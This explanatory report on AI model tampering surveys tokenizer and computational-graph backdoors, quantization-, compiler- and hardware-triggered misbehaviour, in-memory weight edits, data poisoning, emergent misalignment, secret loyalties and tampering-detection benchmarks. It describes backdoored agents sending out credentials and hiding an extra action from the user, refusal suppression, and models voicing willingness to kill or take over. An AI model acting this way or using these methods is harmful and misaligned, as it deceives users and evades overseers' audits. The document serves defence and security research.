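| Chip | The weights, before publication | Differ | Match |
| Memory | The loaded weights, but not the file | Match | Match |

Comparing the file with the original exposes the quantization, compilation and chip attacks if the attacker has republished somebody else's model. But if the attacker publishes a new fine-tuned model, there is no clean original to compare it with, and both the hash and the signature will be correct. Only the attacks on memory require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine. For the others, uploading a model that the victim downloads can be enough.

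### Tokenizers that change the words

The tokenizer uses one table to turn the user's text into numbers and the model's numbers back into text. If someone changes the entries used to convert the user's text, the model receives a different request from the one the user typed. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives the example of a model that interprets "deny" as "allow". Anyone who reviewed the request as text would still see "deny".

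Changing how numbers turn back into text can do more damage when the model is an agent. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, demonstrated three attacks for the security company HiddenLayer, using Microsoft's Phi-4 as the example. Each changed a single entry in the table:

- One rerouted the web addresses that the model wrote through the attacker's server.
- Another turned a harmless request to list files into a command that deleted a file of passwords and keys.
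- The third added an extra action to every tool request, which sent the machine's credentials to the attacker. The attacker's server then replied with an instruction not to mention the extra action, so the model hid it from the user.

Each time, the model correctly produced the same numbers it would have produced with the genuine table, but the tokenizer turned them into the wrong text.

Users can sometimes see signs of such attacks, although *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) says they cannot. In the file-deleting demonstration, the model's report to the user named the destructive command, because the same altered table had decoded the report. An altered entry has no trigger, so it takes effect wherever the model uses that fragment. A tester who reads the agent's raw tool requests would therefore have a good chance of noticing, but someone who reads only the chat might miss it, especially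 if the attacker's server sends the model instructions on what to leave out.

In a safetensors repository, the table is in a separate file, so changing it doesn't change the hash of the weights file. A GGUF file contains both the weights and the table, so changing the table changes the file's hash. Holmes reported in May 2026 that no public scanner looked for this kind of tampering, and recommended signing every file that comes with a model. Holmes works for ControlPlane, which sells supply-chain security services, but the advice follows from how the attack works. A firm that has the developer's original table can also compare its own copy against it.

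The firm may need to do this more than once. NVIDIA notes that an attacker with access to the firm's systems could alter the table while the firm builds its software container, or change a stored copy later. Fine-tuning keeps the existing table, so if the firm fine-tuned a model with a tampered tokenizer, its own assistant would have the same fault.

### Extra steps in the computational graph

Unlike safetensors, formats such as ONNX store the model's architecture in the model file as a computational graph, a network of operations. Someone who edits the graph can add an operation without changing the learned weights.

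In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to two small language models. These operations check each request for a secret phrase and, when they find it, shift the model's internal state in a direction that suppresses refusals. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a harmful request.

The original models complied with none of the harmful test requests. With the altered graph and the phrase, Phi-3 complied with 62% of them and Llama 3.2 3B with 70%. Responses took about 1.2% longer, or roughly five milliseconds, which a user would not notice.

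This backdoor would have little effect on the firm's programmers, who would never type the phrase. It is more useful to an outsider who wants forbidden answers from a company's public chatbot. But a graph can hold other backdoors. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations in which triggers made Phi-3 mini print a fixed phrase and an image model fail to recognize a specific person.

A hash of the complete package would detect the attack, because the edit changes the file that stores the graph. They say that traditional checksums are ineffective against it, but this is true only of checksums that leave out the graph. Their first recommendation is to hash or sign the whole graph.

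Legitimate changes to the graph are a harder problem. Firms often use software that rewrites a graph to run faster, and the rewritten graph has a new hash with nothing to compare it to. The software can also make mistakes. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of one such program on more than 500 models, in which nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. They suggest automatically listing the differences between two graphs for a person to review. The reviewer would have to look closely, because Schulz and colleagues disguised their own backdoor's logic as ordinary model operations.

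### Models that misbehave once rounded

An attacker can publish a model that passes every test at full precision but behaves badly once its weights are quantized, or rounded to lower precision. This is possible because many slightly different numbers round to the same value, so a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one can become identical when rounded.

Researchers demonstrated this on language models in 2024. Their rounded models wrote vulnerable code or worked a particular brand into their answers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF files, where it succeeded on three models and with nine of the format's data types. GGUF's rounding methods are complicated, but the attacker only needs to know a range in which each weight will probably round to the same value. The full-precision model scored about as well on benchmarks as it had before the attack, or better.

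*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who has no influence over the model after uploading it. The user activates the bad behaviour by rounding the model's weights with a common 8-bit or 4-bit method. This could easily happen to the firm in the example, which might test the full-precision assistant on a rented server and then round it to run on its programmers' laptops.

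Hashes don't help much here. The rounded file has a different hash from the full-precision one, but so does every honest conversion.

Rounding broke several of the edited image models described earlier, but it works as a test for tampering only if the attacker hasn't prepared for it.

The best response is to test the rounded copy that people will use. In the basic form of the attack, the behaviour needs no trigger once the weights are rounded, so a tester who looks for vulnerable code or repeated brand names can find it with ordinary questions. Testing would be much less reliable if the attacker had also added a trigger.

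### Backdoors that a compiler switches on

Compilers rearrange a model's calculations to make them faster. In an example from *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a model multiplies its input by 0.1, adds 0.3 and subtracts 0.1. The compiler replaces the last two steps with one that adds 0.2. The two versions are mathematically equal, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds at each step, so their results can differ very slightly.

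Every compiled model that Chen and colleagues measured differed from the original, but by no more than about one millionth, and no prediction in their sample changed. They then trained six image models so that this difference activated a backdoor. Marked images received the attacker's chosen label no more often than chance before compilation, but at least 96.6% of the time after compilation with standard, unmodified compilers.

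Ordinary tests would not have revealed the change. On unmarked images, the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed more than 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models no more suspicious than clean ones. Testing a compiled version isn't always enough either. One backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and hardware, but only at chance level with five others.

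Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, tried a similar attack on four language models with one to three billion parameters. With Inductor, PyTorch's standard compiler, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time on average. Without compilation, 93% of requests containing the trigger still got the correct answer.

These figures overstate the practical danger. The trigger consists of numbers added after the tokenizer has processed the text, so an attacker couldn't type it and would need another way to get it into the model. A second version of the attack needs no trigger, but it works only on requests the attacker chose in advance. It is also unclear how well the backdoor carries over to a different compilation method, because the study's text gives an average success rate of 74%, while the results in its table average 61%.

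The two teams disagree about whether further training removes such backdoors. Wang and colleagues call light fine-tuning an effective defence. Chen and colleagues are more cautious, and their measurements support that caution. Fine-tuning three of their image models cut the backdoors' success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, which is still above the 10%, 10% and 1% or so expected by chance.

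Chen and colleagues also tested 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, none of which were suspected of having been altered. In 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably changed a prediction when the model was compiled. They call these patterns "natural triggers", but the term sounds more alarming than it should, because the researchers deliberately constructed images on which the model was almost undecided between two labels, so a tiny difference could change the prediction. Still, the result means that a disagreement between the compiled and uncompiled versions of a model doesn't prove tampering.

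### The same weights on different chips

Different chips can also produce slightly different results from the same weights. Loose and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B to write vulnerable code on Nvidia's A100 chip but not on its H200. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of cases on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200, compared with 11.8% before this training.

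An auditor with an H200 would have seen only a small rise, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. The attack was not very consistent, since the A100 figure varied by about nine points between repetitions. But an attacker who wants exploitable code in a product doesn't need every attempt to succeed.

An attacker can also select victims by choosing which type of chip triggers a model's corrupted behaviour. Loose and colleagues point out that some types of hardware are concentrated in particular countries, companies or groups of users. In simpler tests, their models could distinguish Nvidia chips from processors made by Amazon and Alibaba. A model that reacts to its hardware could target one cloud provider's customers without recognizing anything in their requests, unlike the coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's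 fictional case.

The attacker must know which model and hardware the victim will use and have access to a machine of the same type. The experiments processed one request at a time, but a busy server usually handles many together, which can change the order of the arithmetic and might weaken the signal. Wang and colleagues suggest changing the number of simultaneous requests as a possible defence against their attack.

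Loose and colleagues also broke the link between chip and behaviour by running the model with more precise 32-bit arithmetic or by setting the least important 10% of the weights to zero. Either change cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 1% with little effect on benchmark scores. However, they tested these defences on a model that only added an invisible mark to its answers, not on the one that wrote vulnerable code. More precise arithmetic also makes the model noticeably slower, and an attacker who expected these defences might find a way around them.

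CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (November 2026) shows the same kind of attack on an agent. Researchers at the security company connected a model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and typed a greeting. The agent opened the calculator when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an A100. The weight files on the two machines had matching hashes.

The model relied on the machines treating extremely small numbers differently. When CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers of about 2⁻¹³⁰ on both machines, the Mac always returned zero and the A100 always returned the correct result. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that CertiK trained part of the model to act as a gate, whose effect depends on whether such a number is preserved or becomes zero.

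The calculator was a harmless stand-in for a real attacker's command. *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* (Antipov, 2026) describes another experiment, in which CertiK altered a different model to weaken its refusals. The original model had refused all 20 test requests on both machines. The altered model still refused them all on the Mac, but none of its answers on the A100 contained the usual wording of a refusal. Of 18 further requests, it refused 17 on the Mac and none on the A100. CertiK checked only for that wording, so some of the answers on the A100 may have been useless rather than harmful.

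The bad behaviour appeared on the Mac in one experiment and on the A100 in the other, so testing on either machine alone could miss it. CertiK recommends auditing a model on the system where it will run, and repeating the tests after any change of hardware, drivers or inference engine. A firm with one type of server can do that, but it is much harder for a model hub, which can't test every upload on every kind of computer its users own.

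### Changing a model in memory

An attacker who can run code on the firm's server can corrupt the model in memory, without preparing a special one. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. They corrupted the model's answers with ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT. As with Sleepy Pickle, the weights on disk stay the same.

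Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that most security software misses this because it monitors the main processor and not the GPU. They work for Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring, so they have a commercial interest in this claim. Their monitor links each GPU operation to the Python code that requested it. They are also developing a way to detect the changes to the weights themselves.

An attacker may also be able to alter weights without write permission. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers used an attack called GPUHammer to show that this can work on a GPU, the Nvidia A6000. A single well-placed flip cut an image model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

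The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when customers share a cloud machine. Error correction, which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a single flipped bit, also had to be off. Nvidia advised customers to turn it on, though this can slow AI models on the A6000 by up to 10%.

GPUHammer sabotages a model by making it almost always wrong, and such a model won't stay in use for long. To subvert a model, an attacker would have to flip particular bits that change one behaviour and preserve the rest. Researchers are also working on targeted bit-flip attacks, and Wang and colleagues cite one on language models from 2026. Error correction makes bit-flip attacks much harder, but it doesn't help against Stojaczyk and Tinoco's method, which uses a program to overwrite the weights. Error correction repairs accidental changes to stored data, and the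 program stores the new values in the normal way.

Models on phones and other personal devices are harder to protect because the developer doesn't control the machine. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 studies of attacks and defences for such models. Half of the proposed defences dealt with intellectual property theft, but only about a quarter of the attacks were of that kind. Some kinds of attack had no published defence. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that integrity is the neglected aim.

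### Use outside laboratories

All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and none of the studies reports their use against real users. The closest real case is the set of malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, where the attackers used the chat template. That choice makes sense because a template attack takes a few lines of text and works on any chip. A backdoor that depends on a compiler or a chip requires retraining a model and guessing how the victim will run it, so it would mainly appeal to an attacker with a particular target.

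Of these methods, tokenizer tampering is the most likely to spread to ordinary criminals. It is about as easy as altering a template, and it doesn't depend on the model obeying a hidden instruction.

Models in use often differ unintentionally from the versions that were tested. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of two large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, reported numerical inconsistencies in their own systems, and Anthropic has traced worse answers from Claude to faults in its serving software. If a firm's assistant behaves differently after a move to new servers, the cause is therefore more likely to be a bug than an attack. But an attacker could benefit if engineers blame the new hardware, because they may then never examine the model.

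## When does tampering change a model's values rather than one behaviour?

Most of the attacks described so far make a model do one thing, such as issue a command or write vulnerable code. An attacker might instead try to change what the model favours across all its work. Researchers often call this a change in the model's values. "Values" here means stable tendencies that show up in many kinds of answer, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

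Two tests help distinguish a change in a model's values from a change in one behaviour. The first is whether the new behaviour appears in situations that the tampering never addressed. The second is whether it remains after someone restores the original prompts, templates and software.

### Four kinds of tampering compared

| Kind of tampering | Reaches situations it never addressed? | Remains after restoring prompts and software? |
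|---|---|---|
| Planted command, as in the Lazarus attack | No | Yes |
| Altered system prompt, as with Grok | Sometimes | No |
| Trained backdoor | Partly | Yes |
| Broad shift of character | Yes | Yes |

A command planted in a few neurons is stored in the model's weights, so installing clean software won't remove it. But this tampering changes only one behaviour, because the model writes the same command every time and otherwise works as before.

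An altered system prompt can affect much more than one behaviour. In May 2025, somebody gave Grok an instruction about one political topic, and it affected answers about baseball. An instruction to favour a certain supplier could influence thousands of decisions that the attacker never thought about. But the behaviour stops when the operator restores the prompt, so the model's own tendencies haven't changed.

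Trained backdoors are harder to classify. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to issue a harmful command when a request contained a certain kind of file path. At one stage of training, the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned text and 92.0% of requests with paths it had never seen. It had therefore learned a general kind of trigger rather than a list of strings, but it still responded with a single command.

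A broad shift of character passes both tests. For example, an assistant trained to write insecure code might also start giving violent answers to questions about friendship, which its training didn't cover. Restoring the prompt won't undo the change.

Reach is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how unfamiliar a situation must be to count. A change that passes the restoration test may still disappear when the developer trains the model again.

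### How an intrusion becomes learned behaviour

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller and more carefully chosen data to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. Both stages adjust the model's weights, so deleting the data later does not remove what the model learned from it.

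Suppose an intruder adds bad examples to the data a firm uses to fine-tune its coding assistant. The next training run adjusts the model's weights to fit them. Even if the firm then discovers the intrusion, revokes the stolen keys, reinstalls every machine and restores every prompt, the assistant will still behave as the bad examples taught it to. To repair it, the firm has to go back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat the training with clean data, which requires knowing when the tampering began.

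*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes three ways to corrupt an agent's training. An attacker can poison a dataset that the developer gets from a public repository or a supplier, tamper with the checkpoint from which the developer starts, or compromise the environment in which a "teacher" model produces sample work for training another model. The third method suggests that an altered prompt could have a lasting effect on a model's weights if the developer records its assistant's work while the prompt is corrupt and later trains a new version on the recordings.

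In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned about poisoned datasets as well as poisoned checkpoints. They describe the danger of a coding agent running an attacker's code, which can happen without any wider change in the model.

Post-training data is mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks on it to come from insiders, who can study the company's filters and write examples that get past them. They also guess that companies vet this data less carefully than web text. Some companies train on users' ratings, so a group of outsiders might be able to tamper with the data by coaxing slanted answers out of a model and then rating those answers highly.

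Reading the training data sometimes exposes the poison. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a language model rate how concerning samples of their own poisoned training data were. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with lower precision. But in Phantom Transfer, an experiment cited by Banerjee and Aarne, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. The results probably differ because Lamerton and Roger's conversations openly encouraged political violence, whereas Phantom Transfer disguised its examples.

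### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for, and didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, the models gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to code. Some of GPT-4o's answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

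*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparison groups in the experiment by Betley and colleagues. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The second group differed from the models that did show the effect only in the apparent reason for writing the insecure code, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

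The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour. The great majority of answers were not misaligned, so "a change of values" here means a higher chance of bad conduct in many areas, not a consistently malicious character.

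Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentence openings and had another model score the completions. To control for the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. One opening was about what the speaker would do if a trusted person betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting.

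GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on this benchmark and 23.1 on a test of deception. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run, and the rest in neither. The two models that showed it consistently each have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with size. But few of the models were that large, and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size, showed it in only one run.

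Other kinds of data may have stronger effects than insecure code, so 200 billion parameters should not be treated as a safety threshold. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists further replications with bad medical advice and with examples of models gaming their tests. It also reports an objection by Minder and colleagues, who consider training only on narrow data an unrealistic stand-in for real training and recommend mixing in harmless data. An intruder who could add only a few examples to a large dataset might produce a much weaker effect than these experiments did.

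**Why it happens.** *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the explanations into three groups and considers the question open:

- Training may strengthen a "misaligned persona" that the model could already imitate. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that predict the effect, and they can control the effect by changing those patterns.
- The model may be responding to the intention or context that the data implies. The educational comparison group fits this explanation well.
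- The cause may lie in the training process. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, which points to training that went on for too long.

These explanations may be compatible, since the implied intention could determine which persona the training strengthens, and the length of training could determine how much. The resulting conduct also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations.

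Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. This worked in five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Early stopping is useful to a firm that runs its own training and doesn't know that some of the data is bad. It doesn't protect against an attacker who trains the checkpoint, because the attacker decides when to stop.

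Emergent misalignment is good evidence that training on narrow data can change a model broadly, but it is less useful as a weapon. Most attackers would not want a model that talks about killing people, because users would complain. If someone trained the firm's assistant to write vulnerable code and wanted nothing else to change, its other answers might change too and reveal the tampering.

Repairs can make a change in values harder to see. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three mitigations that developers use in practice reduced the bad behaviour, but some of what remained appeared only in certain contexts, including after harmless prompts. A broad change may therefore look like a backdoor after a partial repair.

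### Inductive backdoors

Betley and colleagues later described inductive backdoors, which are harder to find in the training data than ordinary ones. To plant an ordinary backdoor, an attacker includes examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour, so a careful reader could find both. Banerjee and Aarne explain that an inductive backdoor needs neither in the data. The model learns both by generalising from other examples, each of which can be harmless.

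The same group found that training on outdated bird names could unexpectedly shift a model's apparent identity. A filter that checks examples one at a time would be unlikely to reject them, because each one looks harmless on its own.

An inductive backdoor changes behaviour broadly almost by definition, because the behaviour appears in situations that the training data never covered. It also has a trigger, so a trigger doesn't rule out a broad change. The method probably gives an attacker less control than an ordinary backdoor, because the attacker has to predict how the model will generalise.

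### Whether backdoors survive later training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, drew attention to this question. Some of its models inserted vulnerabilities into code when a trigger appeared, and Microsoft notes that several safety-training methods failed to remove the backdoors. One was adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Lamerton and Roger report that it can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

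A firm that adapts somebody else's model to its own work usually trains it differently, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of completed tasks. It often then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives both stages when all the firm's data is clean.

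Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When the code contained a trigger comment, the backdoor made the model send a file of credentials to an attacker. Before the clean training, the ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 test cases on each model. They also tested a reinforced version, which the attacker had prepared, without seeing the firm's data, to withstand later training.

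| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Reinforced backdoor, after fine-tuning | Reinforced backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the trigger didn't appear in the training tasks, so the bad behaviour never reduced the model's reward. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate on the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 cases, chance could explain that rise, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether it would happen again.

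Planting the ordinary backdoor in the largest model, the 30B, cut the number of standard software tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, and the firm's training didn't restore the lost ability. A firm that compared its copy's score with the published one would probably have rejected the model. The 7B result is more worrying in this respect, because the clean model solved none of the tasks, so the backdoor caused no visible loss.

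*Malice in Agentland* found a similar result with other kinds of agent. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary of the paper, reinforcement learning made the agents better at their normal tasks but left the attack's success rate essentially unchanged.

Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor much earlier, in pretraining. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. The model with 4 billion parameters still produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered requests, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The largest model's rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was instead a rare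 string hidden in material attached to the request.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so the backdoor didn't cause the drop in performance that Zhan and colleagues saw on their 30B model. The two studies also suggest different effects of model size. Larger models kept more of the backdoor when it came from pretraining, but the 30B model kept less of an inherited backdoor than the 7B model did. Neither study is a safe basis for predicting how a much larger commercial model would behave.

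All of these backdoors led to fixed actions. Hu and colleagues call it an open question whether an attacker could plant equally durable behaviour that adapts to each situation, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into every program.

### How far the 250-document finding goes

An attacker who publishes text on the web can control only a tiny share of a model's pretraining data, but that can be enough to plant a backdoor. Researchers including a team at Anthropic found that about 250 malicious documents could do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training data grew, even though the larger datasets diluted the poison further. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size.

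That extrapolates well beyond 13 billion parameters, and the finding concerned simpler behaviour than running an attacker's command. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents in one test, ten times the original 250, and after post-training their largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of triggered requests, even with 32 attempts at each. With about 500,000 documents, the rate was 20.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a test with an intermediate number of documents gave 0.8%, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but they do show that 250 documents are not always enough.

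A low rate can still matter, because a widely used agent handles many requests. But a trigger that occasionally produces one command is very different from a change of values. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could give a model a sophisticated loyalty, since the attacker can't control which documents survive filtering or how they influence the model.

### Secret loyalties

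Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat to AI integrity. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger to act on it, and if the model planned ahead, it might behave well in situations that looked like tests. An AI company's executives could use such a model to influence policy and public debate on their own behalf.

Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone else's behalf, but may soon acquire them. They think the same kind of poisoned data could produce a simple backdoor in a less capable model and a sophisticated loyalty in a more capable one. If so, the danger would grow as models improve, even if attackers learned nothing new.

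Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even if that meant violence. In other conversations they behaved like normal assistants.

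The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the intended conversations at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. The test and training conversations came from different language models, so the models had learned more than particular phrases. One 7B model, trained without examples of when to hold back, also encouraged action on behalf of other politicians in 19% of cases, mostly for politicians with similar politics. It may have learned to prefer a type of politician rather than one person.

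This goes further than a planted command, but there is no sign that the models made plans, looked for opportunities to help the politician or favoured the politician in unrelated work. The loyalty was also much harder to install than a simple backdoor, which took fewer than 1,000 examples under the same conditions. The experiment therefore shows that a partial version is possible without the abilities that Banerjee and Aarne had in mind, but not that anyone can build the full version.

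Banerjee and Aarne's reassurance about current abilities weakens as models become more capable. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed considerable intelligence and agency, and some information about their own situation. There is still no evidence that an attacker could direct such abilities towards a hidden party's interests across many kinds of work. The agents seem to have been pursuing a better test score, and nobody had trained them to serve an outsider.

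Emergent misalignment is some reason to take the possibility of a secret loyalty seriously, because it shows that narrow training can have broad effects, and the models that showed them most consistently were among the largest. But those effects were crude and often obvious. To be useful to an attacker, a secret loyalty would have to be broad, directed at one party and well hidden, and no experiment described here has produced all three at once.

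### Evidence from real incidents

There is no publicly known case of an intruder changing the values of one of the most capable AI models in use. The reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1 comes closest, but Banerjee and Aarne describe only a way past its safety guardrails, not a wider change in its preferences.

Criminals may have little reason to try to change a model's values, since theft pays better. Governments have stronger motives and more patience, and would not announce a success. The lack of public cases is therefore good evidence that crude attacks of this kind are rare, but weak evidence that careful ones are.

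## Can testing a model's answers reveal tampering?

A firm that suspects tampering can ask its assistant test questions and grade the answers. This requires no access to the weights or the server, so it also works on a model that another company runs. But the test reveals tampering only if at least one question triggers the changed behaviour and the grader can tell the altered answer from a normal one.

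### Six kinds of tampering

In October 2026, Su and colleagues released DIB-Bench, which measures how often graders accept a tampered system's answers. They changed one part of the system at a time. They swapped in a different model, added an override to the system prompt, made a restricted tool look safe, put override text among the documents the model looks up, changed the record of installed software, or edited the answers after the model wrote them.

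The benchmark has 120 artificial tasks, such as answering a question from a supplied text, applying a policy, choosing a tool and refusing to reveal a secret. Su and colleagues gave the tasks to one clean system and six tampered ones. They repeated this with three pairs of models and three random seeds, which produced 7,560 answers in total. Each pair contained the model the system was supposed to run and the one that replaced it in the model swap. The graders included a set of fixed rules and two language models, the open model Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The table shows the share of answers each grader accepted.

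| System | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Different model | 95.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Altered system prompt | 95.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Altered tools | 92.7% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Altered documents | 89.0% | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| Altered software record | 97.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Edited answers | 61.9% | 62.3% | 77.4% |
| Average of the six tampered systems | 88.6% | 89.3% | 94.1% |
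| Clean minus tampered average | 9.0 points | 10.6 points | 5.6 points |

### Whether stronger graders notice less

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger graders accept more tampered answers, and the average acceptance rate rose from 88.6% to 89.3% to 94.1%. Both language models also accepted more clean answers than the rules did, so the gap between the clean and tampered rates is a better measure of whether a grader can tell the two apart. That gap does not shrink steadily with stronger graders, since Qwen3-8B's is slightly wider than that of the rules and GPT-5-nano's is narrower. A stricter set of rules had the widest gap, 12.3 points, but rejected 14.6% of the clean answers.

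Results from two small judges are also weak evidence about strong judges, and the tampered systems in the main study ran small models too.

The acceptance rates are high partly because Su and colleagues built most of the changes to leave the answers correct, so a judge assessing quality should accept them. Telling GPT-5-nano to look instead for signs that a system was breaking its declared policy didn't help. It flagged 54.0% of the clean answers and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt.

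These percentages apply to single answers, but a firm would look at the score for a whole run. In one run of 120 tasks, GPT-5-nano would on average reject fewer than one answer from the clean system, about six from each of the systems with altered tools or documents, and 27 from the system with edited answers. A firm that had recorded the clean score would probably notice the tampering in those last three systems but miss the altered prompt, the software record and the model swap.

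The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of grader. The rules accepted none of the edited answers on tasks about secrets, but 64% of answers from the system with altered tools on tasks that involved choosing a tool. On most other tasks, both systems passed nearly every time. Acceptance under the rules rose from 92.8% to 100% when Su and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, so a firm should investigate an unexplained improvement as well as a drop.

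### A limit on what answers can reveal

Su and colleagues also prove that, whatever the grader, a test of N randomly drawn questions has an advantage of at most Nε. The advantage is the probability that the test raises an alarm on the tampered system minus the probability that it raises one on the clean system, and ε is the average total variation distance between the two systems' answers to the test questions.

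Because ε bounds the total variation distance between the two systems' answers to any one question, the probability that a one-question test flags the tampered system is at most ε higher than the probability that it flags the clean one. Each further question adds at most ε to this difference.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the firm asks 120 questions. The advantage is then at most 0.12, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of clean systems can catch at most 17% of tampered ones. If ε is zero, the advantage is zero however many questions the firm asks. A better judge doesn't raise these limits, because it works from the same answers.

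Some tampering comes close to the limit. If a tampered system gives an unmistakably wrong answer to a fixed share of questions and a clean system never does, the chance of seeing at least one such answer is as follows.

| Share of questions affected | 120 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 70% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 95% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

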